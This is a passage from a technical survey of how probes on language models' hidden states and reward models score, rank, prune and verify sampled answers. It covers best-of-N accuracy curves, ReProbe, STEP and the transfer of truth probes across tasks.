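A probe with a poor AUROC can also do very well in a large pool. Suppose each sample still has a 0.30 chance of being right, but half of the right answers score 0.9 and the other half, which are worded differently, score 0.3. All wrong answers score 0.5. The AUROC is then 0.5, and with two samples the probe is no better than a random pick. With 64 samples, the pool nearly always contains a right answer that scores 0.9, and accuracy is above 99.9%.

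Choosing the best of N answers roughly means picking one from the top 1/N of the scores. For N = 64, that is the top 1.6%, and accuracy depends on what fraction of those answers are right. AUROC averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers, so it mostly reflects the other 98%. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, and right answers have the higher average, accuracy keeps rising towards 100% as N grows. If the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, accuracy eventually falls, because most of the very highest scores belong to wrong answers.

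*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) makes a similar point about verifiers that accept or reject answers. As the pool grows, precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) becomes more important than recall (the share of right answers that the verifier accepts). Missing some right answers does little harm when the pool contains others.

### Accepting an answer instead of ranking the pool

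*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses this kind of verifier mathematically. Suppose it accepts a right answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f. A sample is then both right and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If the system returns the first accepted answer, and fails when it accepts none of the N,

accuracy = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

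The second factor is the chance of accepting at least one answer, which rises towards 1 as N grows. Accuracy therefore rises towards a limit of a/s, the precision on that question.

The ceiling is much lower for hard questions. With τ = 0.8 and f = 0.05, it is 87% for a question the model gets right 30% of the time, but 14% for one it gets right 1% of the time. More samples will eventually produce a right answer to the hard question, but most of the answers the probe accepts will still be wrong.

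False acceptances lower accuracy only slightly when the pool of samples is small. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows that the loss is at most the number of samples times the false acceptance rate, averaged over questions. If the verifier accepts one wrong answer in 1,000, the loss with eight samples is at most 0.8 percentage points.

By the same reasoning, a success after many failures deserves suspicion, which is a central point of *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026). Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If it accepts one in four answers to a question, about 3% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it accepts only one in 64, about 64% are wrong. Human experts rechecked accepted answers for that paper and found that the share of false acceptances rose with the number of attempts needed. Language-model judges underestimated that share.

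A probe can work as an accept-or-reject verifier if the user sets a threshold on its score. In the example with three answers, returning the first sample that scores above 0.6 would be right 86% of the time (0.30/0.35) and take 2.9 samples on average. The best fixed N is six, which gives the right answer 66% of the time. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tests a similar rule, which stops sampling once a verifier's score passes a threshold.

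The threshold works well here because it lies between the scores of the common error and the right answer. On another question, every right answer might score below 0.6, so the rule needs a maximum number of samples. It also needs scores that are comparable across questions.

### Measured curves from 4 to 128 samples

Guo and colleagues report how the accuracy of SWIFT, their hidden-state scorer, changes with the number of sampled answers. The table gives the MATH results for SWIFT and for Starling, one of the reward models they tested.

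| Scorer | Model that wrote the answers | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | Llama 3.2 3B | 39.0% | 49.8% | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| SWIFT | Llama 3.1 8B | 47.2% | 55.4% | 59.4% | 62.6% |
| SWIFT | Ministral 8B | 51.0% | 57.8% | 61.6% | 62.8% |
| Starling | Ministral 8B | 51.0% | 53.8% | 50.2% | 47.0% |

With Starling, 64 samples gave worse results than one. SWIFT's results are harder to interpret because some of the changes are small. Each accuracy comes from 500 questions, so its standard error is about 2.2 points and its 95% confidence interval is about ±4.4 points.

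Comparisons between pool sizes are more precise than this because they use the same questions. If m questions change from right to wrong or the reverse, the net change has a standard error of about √m questions. SWIFT's drop with Llama 3.2 3B is a net loss of five questions, which is no more than one standard error if at least 25 questions changed. Its rise with Llama 3.1 8B between 16 and 64 samples is a net gain of 16 questions, which is more than two standard errors only if fewer than 64 changed. Starling's fall between 4 and 64 samples is a net loss of 34 questions, which is hard to attribute to noise unless well over half of the 500 questions changed.

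Guo and colleagues also compared five training losses for SWIFT on MATH, using three language models, which gives 15 accuracy curves. All 15 rose between 4 and 16 samples, by an average of 3.6 points. Between 16 and 64 samples, seven rose, seven fell and one stayed level, for an average gain of 0.3 points. None of the five curves for Llama 3.2 3B rose in that range. The curves are not independent, because they share test questions and probably sampled answers, but they suggest that SWIFT gained little on MATH beyond 16 samples.

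SWIFT benefited more from large numbers of samples on some other tasks. Its accuracy, averaged over the three language models and the five datasets other than CoinFlip, rose by 6.1 points between 4 and 16 samples and by 1.5 points between 16 and 64. The largest gain between 16 and 64 samples was on code comprehension with Llama 3.2 3B, where accuracy rose from 57.6% to 65.6%.

Training a reward model on the task can keep accuracy from falling as the number of samples grows. When the reward model EurusRM-7B chose among Ministral's answers to multiple-choice algebra questions, accuracy was 48.4% with four samples and 27.2% with 64, compared with 56.6% for a single sample. After EurusRM-7B was fine-tuned on SWIFT's training data, accuracy stayed between 71% and 72% at all three pool sizes tested.

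Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a more recent curve in *TrajSelector*. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter language model to score solutions from a frozen Qwen3-8B by reading its last-layer hidden states at the end of each reasoning step. This scorer is far larger than the other hidden-state scorers described so far, and they trained it on 133,000 labelled solutions. The table shows how many of 260 problems from six sets of competition maths each method answered correctly. EurusPRM was the best of the seven reward models they tested.

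| Method | N = 16 | N = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 104 | 104 |
| Majority voting | 122 | 124 |
| EurusPRM | 122 | 127 |
| TrajSelector | 130 | 137 |
| Pass@N | 161 | 168 |

Doubling the pool gave TrajSelector seven more right answers and majority voting two more, while the ceiling rose by seven. Yu and colleagues report that TrajSelector's average accuracy kept improving up to 64 samples. But seven problems out of 260 is a small gain, and each set has only 30 to 100 problems. The reported averages for pass@N don't match the counts, which are a better guide to the ceiling.

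At still larger pool sizes, picking the single top answer (best-of-n) can be much less accurate than weighted majority voting. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026) finds a gap of more than 10 points at N = 128, averaged over the tasks. Similarly, Piotrowski and colleagues found that best-of-n fell behind even ordinary voting in their larger pools.

Weighted voting would still fail in the example with three answers, because the common error would have the largest total score. But if each sample had a 0.65 chance of giving the right answer and a 0.30 chance of giving the common error, ordinary voting over 64 samples would nearly always pick the right answer, while best-of-n over the same samples would still pick it only 4% of the time.

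### A thousand samples per question

Gekhman and colleagues selected from far more samples, 1,000 for each factual question. The table gives the accuracy of each method. For the second-to-last row, they added the reference answer to the pool whenever the model did not produce it.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
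| Random choice | 16.4% | 12.3% | 11.3% | 13.3% |
| Majority voting | 23.7% | 19.7% | 22.6% | 22.0% |
| Highest answer probability | 23.6% | 20.0% | 23.2% | 22.3% |
| Probe | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Probe, reference answer added | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 32.0% |
| Perfect selector | 44.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% | 44.3% |

The probe was 10.4 points more accurate than a random pick, but only 2.5 points more accurate than greedy decoding, which generates one answer instead of 1,000. Sampling at temperature 1 made the typical answer worse, so most of the probe's gain over a random pick only made up for that loss. The probe was 1.4 points more accurate than choosing the most probable answer, which needs no labels. Gekhman and colleagues' selection results leave out P(True), the best output-based score in their main test, so the probe's lead over that score could be smaller.

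Gemma had the largest gap in the test of hidden knowledge but gained the least from selection. Selecting answers with the probe scored only one point higher than greedy decoding and half a point higher than selecting by answer probability. The probe ordered many more pairs of answers correctly, but this seldom changed which answer ranked first.

Drawing even more samples would probably not help much. For questions about a book's author, the last 200 of Mistral's 1,000 samples added new answers with a combined probability of only 0.003. Nearly all the other samples in that group repeated earlier answers.

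### Missing answers and misranked answers

Best-of-N fails when the right answer is missing from the samples, or when it is there but the selector ranks a wrong answer above it. The share of questions with a missing answer is 100% minus pass@N, and the share with a misranked answer is pass@N minus the selector's accuracy. The table splits the results of three studies this way.

| Study and model | Questions | N | Right answer returned | Misranked | Missing |
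|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Zhu, Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 8 | 88.3% | 7.7% | 4.0% |
| Li and Zhu, Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 8 | 56.8% | 30.3% | 12.9% |
| Yu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Competition maths | 32 | 52.7% | 11.9% | 35.4% |
| Gekhman and colleagues, average of three models | Factual questions | 1,000 | 23.7% | 20.6% | 55.7% |

On MATH-500, misranking caused more than twice as many failures as the lack of a correct sample, so a better scorer could help more than a larger pool. On Yu and colleagues' problems, the lack of a correct sample caused three times as many failures as misranking. Better selection could add at most 12 points there, and further gains would require a stronger model or different samples.

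When a pool of samples lacks a right answer, better sampling may not help, because the probe might not choose the right answer even if it were there. When Gekhman and colleagues added reference answers, every pool contained a right answer, but the probe's accuracy rose only from 23.7% to 32.0%. On the other 68% of questions, the probe still scored a wrong answer highest. Perfect selection from the original pools would have reached 44.3%, so improving only sampling or only selection would still leave most questions answered wrongly.

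A better probe may not recover all of the 20.6% of questions with a misranked answer either. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model may have guessed some of the right answers to these questions. In 1,000 attempts, it can occasionally name the right record label without having stored the fact. The perfect selector picks that sample, but the hidden states may contain nothing that marks it as right.

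### Choosing N on validation questions

Since accuracy can peak at different pool sizes for different models and tasks, the safest way to choose N is to measure the curve on labelled questions that the probe did not train on. The researcher needs only one large pool per question, because smaller pools are subsets of it. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) gives a formula for the average accuracy over all subsets of size k. Sort the N candidates from highest to lowest score, number them from 0, and let α_i be 1 if candidate i is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

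best-of-k = [sum from i = 0 to N − k of C(N − i − 1, k − 1) × α_i] / C(N, k)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. Candidate i wins in exactly those subsets that contain it and take their other k − 1 members from the N − i − 1 candidates below it.

In the presidents question, when the probe overrates John Adams, it ranks the samples in the order Adams, Jefferson, Jefferson, Monroe, Washington. For k = 2, there are 10 possible pairs. The first Jefferson ranks higher in three of them and the second in two, so best-of-2 accuracy is 5/10.

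| k | Best-of-k accuracy | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Five scored answers are thus enough to show accuracy rising and then falling, but a usable curve requires averaging over many questions. The estimates become noisier as the subset size k approaches the pool size N, because the subsets increasingly overlap, and at k = N there is only one subset per question. It therefore helps to draw a pool several times larger than the largest k being studied. Resampling whole questions shows how much of the curve's shape could be due to chance.

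Because each sample takes compute, the best N may be smaller than the one with the highest accuracy. In Guo and colleagues' averages over five datasets, accuracy rose by about half a point per extra sample from 4 to 16 samples, but by only about 0.03 points per extra sample from 16 to 64. A sensible rule is to choose the smallest N beyond which the gain is too small to justify the extra compute or to distinguish from noise. As with the choice of layer, the researcher should then measure accuracy at that N on new questions.

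The curve of accuracy against number of samples applies only to the model, temperature and kind of question used to measure it. Plotting pass@k and weighted voting on the same graph takes little extra work. If pass@k keeps rising while best-of-k falls, the highest-scoring wrong answers are worth reading, since they may share a feature that the probe detects instead of correctness.

A larger N also makes the selected answer's score more likely to be an overestimate, because that score is the highest of N. In the example with three answers, the selected answer at N = 64 nearly always has a score of 0.9 and is nearly always wrong. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) measures this overestimation by comparing confidence with correctness for the selected answers alone. Anyone using the score to decide whether to trust an answer should make the same comparison at the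 N they plan to use.

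## Choosing among unfinished answers

Best-of-n finishes every answer before choosing one, so the model uses as much compute on bad answers as on good ones. A probe can score an unfinished answer, because the model computes hidden states from the first token onwards. If the early scores are accurate enough, the software can drop weak candidates partway through.

If each answer takes 1,000 tokens, 16 answers take 16,000. If the software drops 12 of them after 200 tokens and finishes the other four, it generates 6,400 tokens, or 40% as many. Six full answers would take about as many tokens, so dropping candidates early is only worthwhile if it beats best-of-6.

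Partial answers are harder to judge than finished ones because the model can still correct a mistake or make a new one. If a solution contains "7 × 8 = 54" and then "wait, that should be 56", one step is wrong but the solution may still reach the correct answer. Researchers therefore have to decide whether the probe should predict if each step is correct, as in ReProbe, or if the final answer will be correct, as in STEP.

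### How ReProbe scores a step

*ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) trains a scorer with fewer than 10 million parameters that reads a frozen model's internal values as the model generates text. For each token in a reasoning step, a linear map reduces the hidden states of all layers to a shorter vector. A few transformer layers then combine information across tokens. ReProbe averages the results over the tokens in the step, and a small network turns the average into a probability that the step is correct. A second version replaces the hidden states with the attention weights on the five preceding tokens and the logits of the most likely next tokens.

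The training data came from 10,800 maths problems, with three solutions to each. A language-model judge labelled every step right or wrong. The judge was either DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, or Qwen3-8B, which had written the solutions. Both judges saw the reference answers, so the procedure requires problems with known answers, although Ni and colleagues call labelling by Qwen3-8B self-supervised and say that it needs no verifiable final answers. They put the labelling cost at $200 in one place and at over $2,000 in another.

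ReProbe can guide generation through beam search. The software keeps five partial solutions and has the model write five possible next steps for each. ReProbe scores the 25 candidates, the software keeps the five with the highest scores, and the process repeats until the solutions are complete. All five can come from the same partial solution, so if ReProbe scores one early step too highly, the search can end up with only solutions that contain that step.

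ReProbe can also choose among finished answers, which requires combining each answer's step scores into one. Ni and colleagues give an example of how to do this for process reward models, which score steps from the text, by using the lowest step score as the answer's score. This rule penalizes an answer for a mistake even if the model later corrects it.

### ReProbe against process reward models

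Ni and colleagues compared four versions of ReProbe (two kinds of input, each with two judges) with process reward models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, here measures how well a score finds wrong steps. Random guessing gets a PR-AUC roughly equal to the share of steps that are wrong, so the baseline varies between datasets.

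| Test | Guessing or a single sample | Best reward model | Four versions of ReProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding wrong steps in maths (PR-AUC) | 0.129 | 0.514 | 0.441–0.498 |
| Finding wrong steps in planning and general questions (PR-AUC) | 0.368 | 0.595 | 0.617–0.667 |
| Best-of-n accuracy, eight datasets | 59.8% | 61.5% | 61.9%–62.8% |
| Beam-search accuracy, seven datasets | 67.6% | 71.6% | 70.0%–76.6% |

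ReProbe was slightly worse than the best reward model at finding wrong steps in maths, but better on the other tasks. Beam search relies on comparing continuations of the same partial solution, which the step test did not do because it used only one solution per question. DeepSeek-R1 provided the test labels, and also the training labels for two versions of ReProbe. This could have favoured those versions, but the versions trained on Qwen's own labels did slightly better overall.

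The best-of-n gains were small. With ten samples per question, or five for planning, the ceiling averaged 75.8% over the eight datasets. The best version of ReProbe closed about a fifth of the gap between a single sample and that ceiling, and the best reward models closed about a tenth.

Beam search brought larger gains but used more compute, since it generated 25 candidates for every step. The version with the highest beam-search average scored 76.6% with beam search and 69.9% with best-of-n on the same seven datasets. Most of the difference came from undergraduate proofs and calendar planning. Neither comparison matches the number of generated tokens between the two methods, so the benefit of choosing step by step remains unclear.

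On MATH, beam search did worse than taking a single sample from Qwen3-8B. The single sample was right 92.4% of the time, while beam search reached between 81.8% and 90.3% with ReProbe and at most 89.8% with a reward model. One possible reason is that scoring each step discards solutions with early mistakes that the model would have corrected. Qwen3-8B was already so accurate on these problems that search could lower its accuracy much more than raise it.

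ReProbe also did less well with models that deliberate before answering. Ni and colleagues trained a version for Qwen3-1.7B in its deliberating mode, treating each sentence as a step. Using it to choose among 10 answers gave 60.6% accuracy over five datasets, compared with 52.8% for a single sample. But choosing by the model's own token probabilities, which requires no training, also gave 60.6%, and the best reward model reached 63.0%.

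Reward models and ReProbe seem to detect partly different mistakes. When Ni and colleagues combined the two scores with a logistic regression, PR-AUC on GSM8K rose to 0.674, from 0.613 for the reward model and 0.594 for ReProbe. On MATH, running the reward model only on steps that ReProbe scored as doubtful skipped about 56% of the reward model's evaluations without lowering its performance.

### STEP drops answers when memory runs out

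*Hidden States as Early Signals* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced STEP (Step-level Trace Evaluation and Pruning) for models that write very long solutions. (This Liang is not the one who led the work on CLUE.) STEP's scorer, a network with one layer of 512 units, takes as input the hidden state from the language model's last layer at each blank line, which marks the end of a step.

Liang and colleagues sampled 64 solutions to each problem from past rounds of HMMT, a maths competition, and trained on 5,000 right and 5,000 wrong solutions for each model. They gave every step the label of the whole solution, so a correct step in a solution that ends wrong counts as wrong. They list this as a limitation, but deciding which solutions to keep depends on the chance that each one ends right, which is what these labels train the scorer to estimate. A bigger concern is that they balanced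 right and wrong solutions overall but not within each problem, so the scorer could partly learn which problems are hard.

They therefore ran a within-question test, using 256 solutions per question from Qwen3-4B-Thinking on the 2025 competitions AIME-25 and HMMT-25. They averaged the scorer's output over the first part of each solution, then measured how often a right solution outscored a wrong one to the same question. The scorer did better than mean token confidence. It ranked solutions well early on and improved steadily with more steps.

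This may not conflict with Bulut's finding that a probe was at chance within questions up to token 512, because solutions in the new test could run to tens of thousands of tokens. Even 5% of a 35,000-token solution is 1,750 tokens, well past Bulut's last position.

Measuring progress as a fraction of the finished solution may also have helped the scorer. Wrong solutions tend to be longer, averaging 42,500 tokens on one AIME question versus 35,300 for right ones. At the same fraction, a typical wrong solution therefore gives the scorer more tokens than a typical right one. A solution's final length is unknown during generation, so STEP has to compare solutions that are roughly equally long so far.

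STEP starts all 64 solutions at once and keeps a running average of each one's step scores. To write the next token, the software must store data about every earlier token of every solution, so long solutions eventually fill the graphics card's memory. Ordinary software then pauses some solutions until others finish, whereas STEP deletes the solution with the lowest average. At the end, it takes a weighted majority vote among the remaining solutions.

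For Qwen3-4B-Thinking on AIME-25, STEP generated 22% fewer tokens than ordinary majority voting and took 53% less time. Averaged over HMMT-24 and HMMT-25, it generated 38% fewer tokens and took 58% less time. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the solutions were shorter and filled less of the memory, so STEP reduced tokens by only 5% and time by only 12%.

STEP saved time mainly by avoiding pauses, which accounted for 87% of the saving with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on HMMT-25. Majority voting spent 1,526 seconds waiting and 1,256 generating, while STEP spent 1,024 seconds generating and none waiting. Deleting random solutions whenever memory filled up would also have prevented the pauses, but the main comparison doesn't include that control. The scorer matters for keeping accuracy high while the software deletes solutions.

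Liang and colleagues also report results for weighted voting over all 64 solutions, with none pruned, which lets readers separate the effect of the weights from that of pruning. PRM is Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the process reward model that Li and Zhu tested.

| Model | Dataset | Majority vote | PRM-weighted vote | STEP-weighted vote | STEP with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | AIME-25 | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
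| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | HMMT-25 | 65.0% | 67.5% | 71.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | GPQA-Diamond | 68.1% | 68.7% | 69.2% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek 8B | AIME-25 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek 8B | HMMT-25 | 70.0% | 71.7% | 75.8% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek 8B | GPQA-Diamond | 67.1% | 66.4% | 68.5% | 68.2% |

Pruning never improved on the weighted vote over all 64 solutions, and in five of the six cases it was slightly worse. STEP is therefore more accurate than majority voting because of the weights, while pruning gives up a little accuracy to save time. The competitions have only about 30 problems each, so differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance. The weighted vote was more accurate than the reward model in all six cases, and its scorer for the Qwen model has 1.3 million parameters.

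### Stopping at an intermediate answer

A model that reasons at length often reaches an answer, checks it and then continues. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained a probe to predict whether an intermediate answer is correct. As Kirin notes, the software can then stop the reasoning early. It uses the probe to choose among successive answers within one sample rather than among separate samples.

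Suppose a model reaches one answer after 2,000 tokens and a different one after 5,000, and would otherwise finish after 12,000. If the probe scores the two answers 0.3 and 0.9 and the threshold is 0.8, the software stops at the second answer and saves 7,000 tokens. A lower threshold would tend to save more tokens but would end some solutions before the model corrected a mistake.

An intermediate answer gives the probe something definite to judge, which the opening of a solution may not. When choosing from a pool, researchers could stop solutions early and use the saved tokens to sample more, but the scores would need to be comparable across solutions that stopped at different points.

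### Reading the state before each value in a tool call

A tool call is a structured command that a model writes for another program, with a value for each parameter. *Getting the Parameters Right* trains a probe on the hidden state just before the model writes each value to predict whether that value will be correct. On the same kind of data it was trained on, the probe's AUROC was 0.986, compared with 0.914 for token log-probability.

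For selection, this position has the same limitation as the last token of a prompt. If two sampled calls first differ in the region, one giving Frankfurt and the other Paris, the state before the region is the same for both. The state can reflect which region the model wrote only at the next parameter. The high AUROC therefore mostly measures how well the probe predicts that a value will be hard to fill in.

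The reranking method runs only after the calls are complete, even though it reads hidden states from partway through them. The model writes one call by greedy decoding and samples several others, and each call's score is the average of its parameters' scores. The method can return the highest-scoring call, build a new call by taking each parameter's value from the candidate that scores highest on that parameter, or keep the greedy call's values and remove doubtful parameters. It chooses among these strategies using the training data.

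Building a new call from the candidates' parameter values helps when no candidate is fully correct but each value is correct in at least one of them. For Qwen3-14B without fine-tuning, this raised exact match, the share of calls with every parameter correct, by 7.5 points over greedy decoding. After fine-tuning, a strategy that rarely departs from the greedy call worked better, raising exact match on cloud-network commands from 35.8% to 44.4%. Most gains were smaller. For a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, reranking added 4.4 points on the cloud-network commands but an average of only 0.6 points on six other benchmarks.

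### Kirin's pruning tests

Kirin tried to prune even earlier, while the model was still processing the prompt. Ouro-RLTT runs its layers four times, so the software can copy the hidden state partway through, change each copy slightly and let the copies continue as separate branches. At three layers in each pass, Kirin scored the branches with a probe and kept at most eight. On nine tasks that the probe wasn't trained on, the branch with the best final answer survived 96 of 99 pruning decisions.

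We can learn almost nothing about the probe from this result. In 35 of the 48 tasks, every branch did equally well, so it didn't matter which one was kept. Only about five tasks could have shown a difference between the probe and random pruning.

A later test used ordinary samples, which differ more from one another. For each of 180 hard logic puzzles, Kirin began six answers, continued the two that a probe scored highest after 80 tokens, and returned the one the probe scored higher once both were complete. The table compares this with other methods that use a similar number of tokens.

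| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe keeps two of six after 80 tokens | 45.6% |
| Random pruning, 95th percentile | 43.9% |
| Best of four finished answers | 42.2% |
| Best of three finished answers | 40.6% |

The probe's early choices were better than random. Its lead over best-of-3 was 5.0 points, but the 95% interval ran from −2.2 to 12.2, and pruning used slightly more tokens (868 per question compared with 814). The lead over best-of-4 was equally uncertain. Kirin's probe can therefore predict something from the first 48 tokens of an answer to these puzzles, but it isn't clear that pruning with it beats sampling fewer answers and finishing them all.

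### From choosing answers to writing better ones

If a direction in the hidden states separates right answers from wrong ones, pushing the states along that direction might make the model answer correctly more often. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a direction, including the probe's own weights and the difference between the average states of right and wrong answers. Pushing the states changed the model's output but did not consistently improve its accuracy. One trained method raised the reward during training but did no better than a random direction on 12 new tasks.

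Other attempts also failed:

- On four tasks, changing the hidden states of branches and sampling from them found a right answer 61% of the time, while the same number of ordinary samples found one 75% of the time.
- Ouro-RLTT solved 38% of 50 test puzzles with one pass through its layers and 84% with two, but using a probe to decide which puzzles got more passes was no better than assigning them at random.
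- Kirin fine-tuned a small set of added weights so that a chosen direction would go with right answers. Adding the direction then changed accuracy by 0.8 points, with an interval from −3.6 to 5.0, and the fine-tuning itself lowered ordinary accuracy by 9.4 points.

These tests were small and used one family of models, so they can't rule out other methods. The results are consistent with the fact that a probe needs only a feature that correlates with correctness, and changing that feature may not change whatever makes the answer correct. Kirin's best guess is that nothing in training had connected these directions to outcomes.

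A probe can still improve later answers by selecting training data. *Getting the Parameters Right* first fine-tuned models on a small labelled set, then had them write calls for unlabelled instructions and kept only the calls that the probe scored highly. Averaged over five models and seven benchmarks, fine-tuning on the labelled set alone gave 51.6% exact match. Adding all the models' calls gave 53.9%, and adding only the high-scoring ones gave 59.6%. Selecting the same number of calls by log-probability gave 44.2%.

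## Using a probe on tasks it was not trained on

Researchers trained most of the probes described so far on answers from the same model and dataset they used for testing. A probe that also worked on other models or datasets would save the work of labelling new answers. The evidence on whether probes can do this is mixed, and much of it comes from tests that don't measure how well a probe chooses among sampled answers.

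A linear probe ranks a right answer above a wrong one when w · (h_right − h_wrong) is positive. The conditions for this depend on how the new task differs from the one the probe was trained on.

| Change | Example | What a linear probe needs |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | The same questions with typos or in another language | Rewording leaves right answers ahead of wrong ones along w |
| New dataset, same skill | Trivia from another source | Right and wrong answers differ in the same direction, whatever the topic |
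| New skill | Maths instead of trivia | Both kinds of task share a direction that separates right from wrong |
| New model | Qwen instead of Llama | A way to translate between two sets of hidden states, which may differ in length |

The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how well they match. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite. Suppose that right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same spread in every direction, and that the best probe for the new task has an AUROC of 0.90. A probe trained on another task, whose direction has cosine c with the best probe's, then has an AUROC of Φ(1.28c), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AUROC is 0.74 for a cosine of 0.5, 0.65 for 0.3, 0.55 for 0.1 and 0.35 for −0.3.

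### Ten datasets and the problem of reversed probes

Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of their ten datasets and tested them on the others. For each test dataset, they used the token and layer that worked best there, a choice that requires labels for the new task. Most scores for Mistral-7b-instruct were above 0.5, and the other models gave similar results.

The score was the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so that it also counts reversed signals. This makes sense for studying the model, because a probe with an AUROC of 0.2 still separates right answers from wrong ones, but with the wrong sign. But a user who selects answers with that probe will do worse than choosing at random. If 40% of samples are right and the probe chooses between two, an AUROC of 0.2 within each question gives 26% accuracy. The reported score would be 0.8, and an actual AUROC of 0.8 would give 54%. Reversing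 the sign would fix the probe, but the user needs labelled answers from the new task to find out that it is reversed.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports an extreme example. Probes trained on simple affirmative statements separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of the statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. By Orgad and colleagues' measure, this would count as nearly perfect transfer. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

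The measure also can't fall below 0.5, so a score slightly above that is weak evidence of transfer. With the roughly 650 test questions in the Math dataset, a useless probe's AUROC would typically be about 0.02 above or below 0.5, and the measure would be above 0.5 in either case.

Orgad and colleagues then subtracted from each probe's AUROC that of a baseline that needs no training, the lowest logit among the answer's tokens. For Mistral-7b-instruct, this baseline had an AUROC of 0.75 on TriviaQA, 0.71 on Math and 0.53 on Winobias. Probes trained on one task rarely beat the baseline on another. The main exceptions were between tasks that need similar skills, namely among three sets of factual questions and among three tests of common sense and inference. Transfer between TriviaQA and Math was stronger in one direction than the other, which the researchers could not explain.

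A probe trained on other tasks may have the same AUROC as the logit baseline and still detect something different, because the two scores can make different mistakes. Combining them would show whether the probe adds anything. If it doesn't, there is little reason to use it, since anyone who can read the hidden states can also read the logits.

### How similar the directions are

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained logistic regression probes on seven datasets and compared the probes' weights. They mainly used the last layer of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct at the token that ends the answer. Probes carried over among three sets of factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), but not between the biology or maths datasets and the rest. This fits the earlier finding that a probe trained on trivia, using only the question,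 failed on GSM8K.

The cosine between the TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes was above 0.7, while most other pairs had cosines below 0.5. Azizian and colleagues loosely call these other pairs nearly orthogonal. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions, the size of this model's hidden states, typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, so a cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 is much more overlap than chance would produce. Noise in the training data also makes directions differ, so it would help to compare these values with the cosine between two probes trained on separate halves of the same dataset.

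Pairs of probes with higher cosines transferred better, but the cosine explained only 35% of the variation in how much AUROC fell. One reason may be that hidden states vary far more in some directions than in others, which an ordinary cosine does not account for. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) uses a version that does, and it explained at least 95% of the variation in transfer. The paper also argues that a general truth direction can exist alongside directions specific to one domain. If so, a probe trained on one task may rely on a domain-specific direction because it works better on that task.

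Azizian and colleagues also found that hidden states from different tasks form separate clusters, and suggest that this is why transfer fails. But clusters alone can't explain a low AUROC. All the answers to a question belong to the same task, so shifting a whole cluster doesn't change how the probe ranks them.

Such a shift does affect accuracy at a fixed threshold, which makes some transfer results hard to interpret. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* tests probes on three datasets without refitting them and compares their accuracy with a baseline that always guesses the more common label. On average, a Llama probe beat this baseline by 18.9 points on the dataset it was trained on and by 15.2 points on the others. Gemma and Qwen probes did worse than the baseline on average when moved to another dataset. Some of that loss could come from a bad threshold, in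 which case the probes might still rank answers well.

### Selecting answers with a borrowed probe

Li and Zhu tested whether a probe can select answers on a dataset it was not trained on. They trained HSRM, their hidden-state scorer, on GSM8K or MATH-500 and used it to choose among eight solutions to each problem in OlympiadBench, a dataset of olympiad-level maths. For all four sizes of Qwen3 and both training sets, HSRM was more accurate than the text verifier EORM and close in accuracy to the 7-billion-parameter process reward model. All the methods were far below the pass@8 ceiling.

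This result and the test across ten datasets can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Li and Zhu tested transfer from maths to harder maths, and Orgad and colleagues also found transfer between tasks that need similar skills. The probes were also trained differently. Orgad and colleagues' probes could rely on signs that the model can answer a certain kind of question, and those signs may change with the task. HSRM's pairwise loss doesn't reward detecting those signs.

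The two studies also used different baselines. Li and Zhu compared the transferred scorer with EORM, a weak baseline, but not with token probabilities. They did compare token probabilities with a scorer trained on 150 OlympiadBench problems, which beat the best surface feature by only 0.6 to 1.6 points. For three of the four models, that feature was the solution's total log-probability. The transferred scorer's lead over log-probability was also small, unless training on other datasets worked better than training on OlympiadBench. HSRM's transfer is useful evidence that a scorer can be reused within maths, but it doesn't show that the reused scorer adds much to the output probabilities.

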